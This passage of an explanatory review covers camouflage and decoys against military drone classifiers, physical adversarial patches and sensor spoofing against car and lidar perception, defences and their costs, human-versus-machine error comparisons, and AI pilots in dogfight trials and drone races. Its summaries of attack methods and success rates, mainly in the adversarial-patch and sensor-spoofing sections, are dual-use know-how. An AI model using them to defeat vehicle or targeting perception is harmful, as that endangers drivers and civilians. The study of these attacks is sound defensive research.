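Camouflage against classifiers has since reached the battlefield. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of Russian army trucks covered in white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for a drone's classifier. He said developers would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain it, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

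Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well the paint works. Charter97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes pro-war Russian channels that doubt that it works. Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to a human operator and may not affect infrared cameras. The evidence is somewhat better for an earlier trick, in which Russian crews laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, though she gave no figures.

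Decoys cause false alarms instead of misses. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes a fake Patriot air-defence launcher. Russian bloggers recognised it as fake only on a second look at the strike video, when they noticed its wooden interceptors and the wrong type of generator. Russia also sends decoys among its attack drones. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, which relays an Associated Press investigation, reports that these decoys look the same on radar as armed drones and make up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine.

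Better software can't tell armed drones from decoys if their radar returns are identical. If fewer than half the drones carry a warhead, a classifier that labels them all "armed" is wrong more than half the time, while one that labels them all "decoy" lets every warhead through. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, another version of the investigation, reports that one type of decoy also carries a live camera that helps Russia locate Ukrainian air defences.

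### Patterns computed against a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by computer search, to make a network give a wrong answer. Early researchers altered image files, and *Rogue Signs* (2018) warned that such attacks do not translate directly to the real world. Its experiments altered harmless signs and logos so that a network classified them as traffic signs. In the same year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that stickers on a real stop sign made a network misread it in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had trained that network themselves, whereas *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

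Printing and photographing a pattern both change it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that printed colours differ from those on the screen, and that a real camera records different pixel values between frames of an unchanged scene. The physical tests also vary in quality. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that many studies present isolated successes without a measure for fair comparison.

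*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial sign recognition systems against published attacks. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain functions of these systems but not against others, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

Part of the explanation is that commercial systems remember signs. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory for a while, even if later frames don't show it. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack works in any one frame, and assume for simplicity that the $n$ frames are independent. Then

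$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 50\%$ and ten frames, an attacker hides a real sign 0.1% of the time but gets the car to accept a false one 99.9% of the time. The actual difference is smaller because frames aren't independent. A pattern that works at one distance will probably also work a metre closer.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the commercial tests, focused on the easier task of faking signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, they made patterns that look like logos or street art but that a network mistakes for traffic signs. The table shows how often this worked against research networks in real video recorded at various distances and angles.

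| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers then drove two commercial cars past false signs, ten times for each combination of sign and position, and the cars' displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs. This is strong evidence that some commercial systems are vulnerable, but the team tested only two cars, on a sunny afternoon, and counted a run as a success if the false sign appeared on the display. They tested whether a false sign would make a car brake only in simulation. There, their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs, while older patterns never did because the car detected them too late.

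An attack can also overfit to one network, much as a classifier can overfit to its training data. One older pattern that Ma and colleagues tested worked 98.6% of the time on the network its designers had used, but no more than 20.4% on any of seven others. The new pattern worked between 42% and 100% of the time on networks it hadn't been designed for. It was less successful at looking ordinary. Of 121 people surveyed, only 21% mistook it for a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

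Work from 2026 has moved closer to the aerial view that a weapon would have. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), printed patches lowered a detector's confidence in vehicles filmed from above, in some cases to about a fifth of its normal level. But the type of patch that worked best in digital tests was generally not the best in the real videos. The vehicle camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework* (2026) succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of network. These rates were about 10% lower than in simulation.

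The gap between simulation and reality can also help an attacker. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) used a simulator to search for image changes that make a robot leave its course, then tried them on the real robot. The simulator predicted about two-thirds of the real failures, but 28 changes that looked harmless in simulation made the real robot fail. Testing a system against deception only in simulation could therefore miss attacks that work on the real system.

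### False signals sent to a sensor

A third method is to send the sensor a misleading signal without altering the target. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of each laser pulse, so a false or delayed return can make an object appear in the wrong place. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a lidar detected two walls that weren't there. It also describes experiments in which researchers sent false satellite-navigation signals or projected traffic signs in view of a car's camera.

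A false signal must also deceive the software that interprets the sensor's data. When *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed known false signals into Baidu's driving software, Apollo, none of them made it detect an obstacle. A real car reflected far more points, over a wider angle, than the attack could imitate. Attacks have become more capable since then, but tests of them still cover few conditions. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive lidar, but tested this only at low speed, in dry weather and with one family of sensors.

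Many cameras respond to infrared light, which people can't see, so it can deceive a camera without a human supervisor at the scene noticing anything unusual. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for infrared attacks on 12 sign classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training, which uses training images altered to confuse the network, prepares it for the worst case by solving

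$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured the cost in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), using small photographs in ten classes. Their opponent could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, worst changes found |
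|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The network became much harder to fool, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by eight points. Training also took roughly eight times as much computation, because the search for each harmful change took seven extra passes through the network. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised the accuracy under attack to 74% on the same photographs with a much larger training effort. These figures apply only to the set $\Delta$ used in the test, so a network that withstands tiny changes in brightness may still miss a man behind a fir tree.

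Using several types of sensor forces the opponent to deceive more than one of them, but only if the software gives each enough weight. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how removing an object from lidar data can lead to a collision when lidar dominates the combined result.

The rule for combining sensors also matters. The first section described a hypothetical public road with 100 military vehicles among 10,000. This example adds a second sensor to the detector, which is as good as the first and makes independent errors.

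| Rule for reporting a target | Correctly reported | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81 | 19 | 25 | 76% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99 | 1 | 965 | 9% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians far better, but it lets an enemy hide a tank by deceiving just one of them. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the enemy must deceive both to hide a tank, but a decoy needs to fool only one. An army worried about missing tanks therefore has a reason to choose the second rule, even though it produces nearly 40 times as many false alarms.

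Checking for consistency over time involves a similar trade-off. Tracking can bridge a few bad frames, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that spoiled more than 70% of detections had no effect on the driving system as a whole. Requiring ten clear frames in a row before accepting an object makes objects harder to fake, but an attacker can then hide a real object by spoiling only one frame in ten. It also delays detection. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 4.6 metres before the system accepts the object. Attackers can also plan for this defence by making their deception consistent over time, as *FlyTrap* (2025) did with a patterned umbrella that drew commercial tracking drones dangerously close.

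### Consequences for civilians

Deception can redirect an attack as well as prevent one. A missile aimed at a decoy launcher lands where the decoy stands, which may be next to someone's house. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train its drones to detect the dazzle pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Anyone could then make an abandoned bus in a village a target by painting the pattern on it with white paint.

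Efforts to counter camouflage can also endanger people who did not use it. If drones keep missing striped trucks, their developers can lower the score a vehicle needs to count as a target or train the classifier to accept a wider range of vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warned RFE/RL about the second option, saying that a classifier trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. Ukrainian drones already attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. On the invented road, raising the single sensor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would add 495 civilian vehicles to the list of targets.

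Civilians can also resemble a target by accident. If the classifier mistakes one civilian van in a thousand for a military truck, a road that carries 100,000 vans will produce about 100 false targets. An enemy, by contrast, has to search for the one paint scheme in a thousand that causes an error.

Failing to detect a person matters when software checks an area for civilians before a strike. The Marines escaped detection because they didn't move or look like the people in the training data. A family crawling out of a collapsed building, or carrying a mattress over their heads, might go undetected for the same reason.

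## People and machines compared on degraded images

A soldier watching the same video might recognise the family with the mattress at once, or might miss them too. For about a decade, vision researchers have run laboratory experiments comparing how well people and neural networks recognise degraded images. Typically, a program blurs a photograph or adds noise to it, and the person and the network each choose one of 16 everyday labels, such as dog, car or chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

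### The record from 2018 to 2021

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three well-known neural networks of the time in 12 experiments with 82,880 human trials. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. People and networks did about equally well on images with missing or false colours. People did better on everything else, slightly at low contrast and by a wide margin with blur, noise and rotation. At one level of noise, people got 50–60% of the images right while the networks were close to chance. In strong noise, one network labelled almost everything "bottle".

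The team then trained networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on but improved little on others. A network trained on images with random black and white pixels did no better than chance when every pixel was slightly too light or too dark, although the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, again showing people each image for 200 milliseconds. By then, the best models beat people on 12 of the sets. People still did better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images whose texture and shape conflict. The size of the training set mattered more than the network's design. The strongest models had trained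 on between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with about one million for a standard network. Some of their gain may come from having trained on distortions that are common on the web.

Adversarial training, the standard defence against tiny changes computed to fool a network, made networks worse at this test. The more strongly a network had been trained against such changes, the more accuracy it lost to random distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

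### LAION-C

For *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that they should hardly occur even in a web-sized training set:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colours apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
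- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with scraps of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. The shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object at the highest strength. Applying the distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes produces about 131,000 images.

Nineteen students classified 600 images each. They sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They first had ten minutes of practice on different distortions, and they earned a bonus for each block of images in which they got more than 90% right. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" for each distortion is probably the best of about six students.

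The team tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Best model" is the most accurate on that distortion of the 18 models whose scores the paper lists in full. EVA-G has the highest overall score, and ResNet-50 is an older design.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
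|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

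The best models score about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and much higher on the other three. But only four of the 18 models beat the best people's average of 55.2%, and nine beat the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1%.

EVA-G's overall lead depends on which distortions the designers chose. On the first three, it averages 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best people. On the last three, it averages 77.2%, compared with 46.5% for the best people. Real conditions aren't an even mix of the six distortions, so neither average predicts whether the model or people would do better in fog or through a scratched lens.

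Some of the models' advantage may also come from shortcuts. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the bits of background still visible to recognise an object covered by stickers.

The team also trained one large network on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the distorted images still held plenty of information that neither people nor models without this training had used. People had beaten every model on the strongest vertical lines, but the training raised the network's accuracy on them from 19.4% to 90.0%. As in 2018, a network trained on the right distortion is very hard to beat. The students didn't get the same training, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved.

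### Error consistency

Two observers with the same score may still fail on different images. Simply counting how often they agree isn't a good way to find out, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore proposed a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It is a form of Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

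$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $p_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, $p_{\text{exp}}$, is what this share would be if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. If they actually agree on 76% of images, then

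$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25.$$

Error consistency, written $\kappa$, measures how much two observers' errors overlap. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate observers, $\kappa$ can be read as the proportion of answers that one copies from the other. A value of 0.25 would result if one observer copied a quarter of the other's answers and gave the rest independently.

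$\kappa$ is harder to interpret when the two accuracies differ. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and the person also fails on every image the machine gets wrong. They agree on 85% of images, the expected agreement is 77%, and $\kappa$ is only 0.35, although their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow. A low $\kappa$ between people and a very accurate model may therefore partly reflect the model's accuracy.

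Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that, in the 2021 experiments, the errors of people and even the best networks agreed only about half as much as the errors of two people. Models of quite different designs tended to fail on the same images. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data because nobody had calculated how uncertain the agreement values were. They still found a gap between people and machines, but many of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. A ranking of models by how human their errors look therefore means little without error bars.

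*LAION-C* adds less on this point because each image had only one human answer. No model's $\kappa$ with the students was higher than about 0.45, but this can't be compared with how well two people agree on the same images.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models with the 2021 human data. They grouped the distortions by how much each lowered people's accuracy, so that they could compare mild blur with noise that was equally hard for people. People again agreed with each other more than with almost any model, in both the moderate and the hard groups. Convolutional networks, the older design, made errors fairly similar to people's under moderate distortion, but under strong blur or noise their $\kappa$ with people fell almost to zero. A model's errors may therefore resemble a person's in light haze but differ considerably in thick fog. Because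 the study reused the 2021 human data, it isn't an independent replication.

Xu and colleagues also found that people's accuracy varied less from one distortion to another than the models' did. Their method may exaggerate this, since distortions grouped by their effect on people will affect people to a similar degree. But the scores in *LAION-C* show the same pattern. The average person's accuracy varied by 42 percentage points across the six distortions. All nine models that beat the average person overall had a wider range, from 44 points for GPT-4o to 76 for a version of CLIP.

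Networks and people make different errors partly because they use different features. In an experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, researchers gave pictures of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by shape and answered "cat", while standard networks tended to go by texture. Some newer models rely more on shape, though those tested in 2021 still relied on it less than people did. If this carries over to vehicles, zebra stripes on a truck should confuse a network more than a person, because they change the truck's texture but not its outline.

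### What different errors mean for checking a machine

Armies often propose to have a person check the machine's labels. None of these experiments tested such a check, but error consistency gives a way to estimate what it could achieve. Suppose the only labels are "military" and "civilian", and the machine and the person each label 80 of 100 vehicles correctly. The table shows how the cases divide.

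| $\kappa$ | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Wrong among agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 68 | 8 | 24 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20.0% |

The machine makes 20 errors in every row. The person disagrees with 16 of them at $\kappa = 0$, eight at 0.5 and none at 1. A person is most useful as a checker when the person and the machine make errors on different vehicles.

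Xu and colleagues see human-like errors as an advantage because people can predict them more easily and find them more acceptable. That seems right for a machine that works alone among people, such as a driverless car. But when a person checks the machine's work, fewer errors go unnoticed if the machine's errors are as unlike the checker's as possible. This also suggests that a second person would be a worse check on the first than a machine of the same accuracy. Models tend to fail on the same images, so a second model may not be much of a check on the first model either.

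If a person and a machine are each 80% accurate, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree, so a person who always overrules the machine is still 80% accurate. Comparing their answers helps only if disputed cases get a closer look or lead to a safe default such as holding fire. That default also means missing some real targets, as does requiring two sensors to agree.

All this assumes that the person judges the picture before seeing the machine's label. If a checker's own errors are unrelated to the machine's, but half the time the checker accepts its label without looking properly, then by Klein and colleagues' result $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the checker disagrees with eight of the machine's errors instead of 16. Even a very capable analyst could do this when hurried.

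The number of labels also matters, because with 16 labels two observers can both be wrong and still disagree, which shows that at least one of them has made a mistake. Xu and colleagues measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same label. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to matching people on this measure, apparently because the image itself resembled a particular wrong category. A checker may therefore make the same mistake as the machine, such as taking a harvester for a tank.

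### How far the results reach

A drone operator can usually look for longer than 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues chose the short glimpse in 2018 and 2021 to make the comparison fair, because the networks they tested process an image in a single pass, but they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. Klein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Netta Ollikka and colleagues whose title gives its finding: *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time*. *LAION-C* allowed 2.5 seconds, which is longer but still leaves no time for a second look or a colleague's opinion. People in combat, however, may have little time and may be frightened or exhausted, whereas *LAION-C* excluded a participant for extreme tiredness.

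The images were also single photographs. A vehicle that is unrecognisable in one frame may become obvious when it moves, and an operator may know that a farm lies at the end of the road. Machines can also use movement and context, through tracking software or a map, so it isn't clear whether people or machines gain more from them.

Every image showed one of the 16 objects, each appeared equally often, and "none of these" wasn't an option. The experiments therefore don't show how often people or machines would raise false alarms in a search where most objects aren't targets.

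The observers in *LAION-C* were students identifying cats and chairs, not image analysts identifying vehicles seen from above. Analysts train for years on the kind of picture they interpret, which could help them as practice on the distortions helped the network. The reported comparison between Project Maven's software and military analysts is closer to what analysts do.

The closest laboratory evidence on unusual angles comes from experiments that Wichmann and Geirhos review. Networks that recognised 70–80% of ordinary photographs fell below 20% in most cases when shown the same kinds of object from awkward viewpoints, and even the best stayed below 50%. People can easily recognise the objects in the published examples. But the experimenters searched for the viewpoints that were hardest for networks, and the networks were trained mostly on everyday photographs. A network trained on aerial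 images would probably do much better on views from above.

Finally, no opponent chose the distortions in these comparisons. If one could choose among the six in *LAION-C*, EVA-G would still outperform the average person, since its lowest accuracy is 48.8%, on the mosaic, and the average person's is 29.1%, on the stickers. But a real opponent could also compute a pattern to add to the image. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels as a crocodile after each pixel is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. They conjecture that no change that small could make a person see a crocodile. Nobody has proved this, partly because the usual methods of searching for such changes need access to the network's internal calculations, and researchers have no equivalent access to a brain.

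## Aircraft and racing drones that beat people

In these laboratory experiments, people and networks only had to name what a picture showed, whereas a pilot also has to steer. Machines have beaten some of the world's best pilots, first in a flight simulator and later in races with real drones weighing less than a kilogram. The drone races are the clearest public evidence that software trained in simulation can beat people in the real world. In most of the simulated and real contests, though, the machine either received its opponent's position or had a map of the objects it had to find.

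### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight companies fought one another in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, Heron Systems' Falco, then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual reality simulator (DARPA, 2020). Banger had recently graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, which C4ISRNET describes as reserved for top fighter pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he lost all five fights.

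Aviation Today (2020) reported that Falco had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which never happens in real combat. An aircraft's state includes its position, speed and orientation, so Falco never had to find Banger's aircraft. A real jet has to measure its opponent's state with radar or cameras, or receive it by radio, and the opponent can jam the radar or fly outside the sensors' view. The organisers could give Banger only part of this information, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). The 5–0 score therefore reflects a difference in information as well as in flying, and how much each contributed can't be determined from five fights.

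The simulator may have helped Falco in other ways. The Next Web (2020) raises the possibility that Falco was exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and quotes the programme's manager, call sign Animal, as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". The simulated agents had also not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Banger had an unrealistic advantage too, since he could turn at nine times the force of gravity without feeling it.

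### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved from simulators to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The programme still developed its agents in simulation, but it isn't clear how much of Falco ended up in the aircraft.

The early flights used a real jet but simulated opponents and weapons, so they mainly tested whether the software could control the jet. DARPA (2023) reported that a safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme's manager, said his team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He called this normal for a move from virtual to live flight, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the differences.

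The first dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots followed in autumn 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within about 2,000 feet (600 metres) of each other. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) notes that safety pilots were on board throughout.

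Getting there took less than a year from the first installation of the agents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers therefore did not simply copy a winning program from the simulator into a jet, though the number of lines doesn't show whether they were correcting errors in the simulator, adding safety limits or doing routine work.

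DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents the flights as progress in trust and teamwork between people and machines. DARPA and the Air Force don't appear to have published a score, or to have explained whether the software located the other aircraft with its own sensors, received the position by radio from its opponent, or used some other method. The flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter close to another one under supervision, but without a score we can't tell whether Falco's 5–0 advantage carried over to real aircraft.

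### How Swift flies a race

Drone racing provides better evidence because the results are public. Human pilots steer a drone through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the winner of the first autonomous competition, in 2016, passed only 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds. Later autonomous drones flew faster laps than expert pilots, but only with motion capture, a set of external cameras that measures a drone's exact position.

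*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer. Its software works in stages.

First, a neural network searches the camera image for the corners of the square gates, up to 30 times a second. Swift has a map of where each gate stands on the track, so it can then calculate the drone's position from where the corners appear in the image.

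A second estimate comes from odometry, which follows small details from one image to the next and combines them with measurements of acceleration and rotation. Odometry supplies an estimate 100 times a second, but its errors accumulate, especially when fast flight blurs the images. Swift uses the gates to correct this drift. In simplified form, with $\hat d$ for the estimated drift and $p$ for position,

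$$\hat p = p_{\text{odometry}} - \hat d, \qquad \hat d \leftarrow \hat d + K\big[(p_{\text{odometry}} - p_{\text{gate}}) - \hat d\,\big].$$

The factor $K$ is small when the gate reading is unreliable, so a doubtful reading changes the estimate only slightly.

A small control network then receives 31 numbers and no images. Fifteen of the numbers describe the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, 12 give the positions of the next gate's corners, and four repeat the previous command. The network outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives.

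The team trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the reward was

$$r_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + r_{\text{view}} + r_{\text{smooth}} - r_{\text{crash}},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate. The first term rewards progress and the others reward keeping the gate in view, flying smoothly and not crashing. With 100 simulated drones practising at once, training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

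The last stage corrected the simulator. The network flew the real track for about 50 seconds, guided by motion capture, while the drone's own sensors recorded what they would have reported. The team compared the two records and built a model that generated similar errors in the position estimate. They also compared the drone's real accelerations with the simulated ones. For each simulated moment, they looked up the five most similar real moments and corrected the acceleration accordingly:

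$$a = a_{\text{sim}} + \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \Delta a_i.$$

The network then trained further in the corrected simulator. For the races themselves, the team relied on the onboard sensors alone.

Swift depended on more real data than those 50 seconds. The team had also fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to flights on the same track, and its battery and motor models to flight logs. They compare this to the week of practice the human pilots had on the track, which seems fair for a race, but it means nobody tested Swift on an unfamiliar track.

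Swift's makers compared it in simulation with three other methods, including one that used domain randomization. Every method finished in an idealised simulator, and the fastest was a conventional program that followed a precomputed path. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, only Swift completed a lap. The comparison favours Swift, because the sensor errors came from the model it had trained with. But Swift was still the only method that completed the track reliably when the others were given the same model.

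### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. That is 15 wins in 25 races, and if Swift and the champions had been evenly matched, it would still have won at least that many about one time in five. The lap times are more convincing evidence that Swift was faster, because over hundreds of laps its average was better than that of each of the three champions. It was also more consistent, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

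The autonomous drone Swift lost ten races: four because it hit a gate, four because it collided with its opponent, and only two because it was slower. Swift had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, whereas human pilots slow down when they have a comfortable lead.

Swift and the human pilots flew drones with the same weight, shape and motors, but they had different information. Swift's sensors measured acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel. The human pilots had a better camera, which provided 120 images a second. Kaufmann and colleagues put Swift's reaction time at 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres a second, roughly the top speed on that track, a drone flies about four metres in the time between those reactions.

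Swift's perception relies on the track looking as it did in training, and the team warns that the system can fail if it doesn't. According to a Japanese account published by NEDO, a government research agency, Swift couldn't handle some conditions, such as too much light in the room. Human pilots adapted better to such changes. They could also hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

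### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, teams at a competition in Abu Dhabi had to race without some of the advantages Swift had. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. Each drone had one camera, which recorded images row by row, and inertial sensors. Teams still had training data and maps of the track in advance, according to MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by one of the competitors.

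A team from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial and the knockout contest against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained its gate-finding network on seven synthetic images for every real one. Most of the synthetic images were made by placing a picture of a gate, stretched and recoloured at random, on a background such as a warehouse or car park. The team trained a second network, which set the motor speeds directly, in simulation, with domain randomization that varied many physical properties by up to about 50%. Unlike Swift's control network, it had no further training on errors recorded by motion capture.

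MonoRace beat three former world champions in a row. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents have no recorded times. Neither drone has a recorded time for the final. Human times in the other races after the quarter-finals ranged from 19.14 to 20.74 seconds, so MonoRace was clearly fast. But it also won partly because it stayed in the air when its opponents didn't, and the contest was only three races.

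Other autonomous entries did much worse, and at least two failed to record a time in the quarter-finals. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's drone, which won podium places in several events but reached only 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100. The headline result therefore describes the best of several attempts to move from simulation to reality.

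In the Delft team's tests, real completion times closely matched the simulated ones for each of six control networks, but crash rates didn't match as well. Although all six networks finished roughly 90% of simulated runs, the one that won the time trial finished only five of its seven real flights. Both crashes happened because an acceleration sensor had reached the end of its range. More generally, Bahnam and colleagues say the simulator predicted crashes poorly because it didn't accurately model errors in estimating the drone's position from images.

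In a rematch in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat a drone built by TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, in the last race of a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes him waiting for the drone to make a mistake on a course "he knew by heart". The drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.03 seconds, according to the organisers' release in ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The 5–4 result shows that a machine's earlier win over three champions hadn't settled whether machines race better than people, but it is too close to show that people had regained the lead, particularly since the pilot, drone and team had all changed since 2025.

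The rules of another contest, the AI Grand Prix, require teams to move from simulation to real drones. Drone Champions League announced virtual qualifying races for spring 2026, followed by training on real drones and a live final planned for November in Columbus, Ohio. Comparing the teams' virtual and real rankings would show how well success in simulation predicts success in flight, though the rankings would compare machines only with each other.

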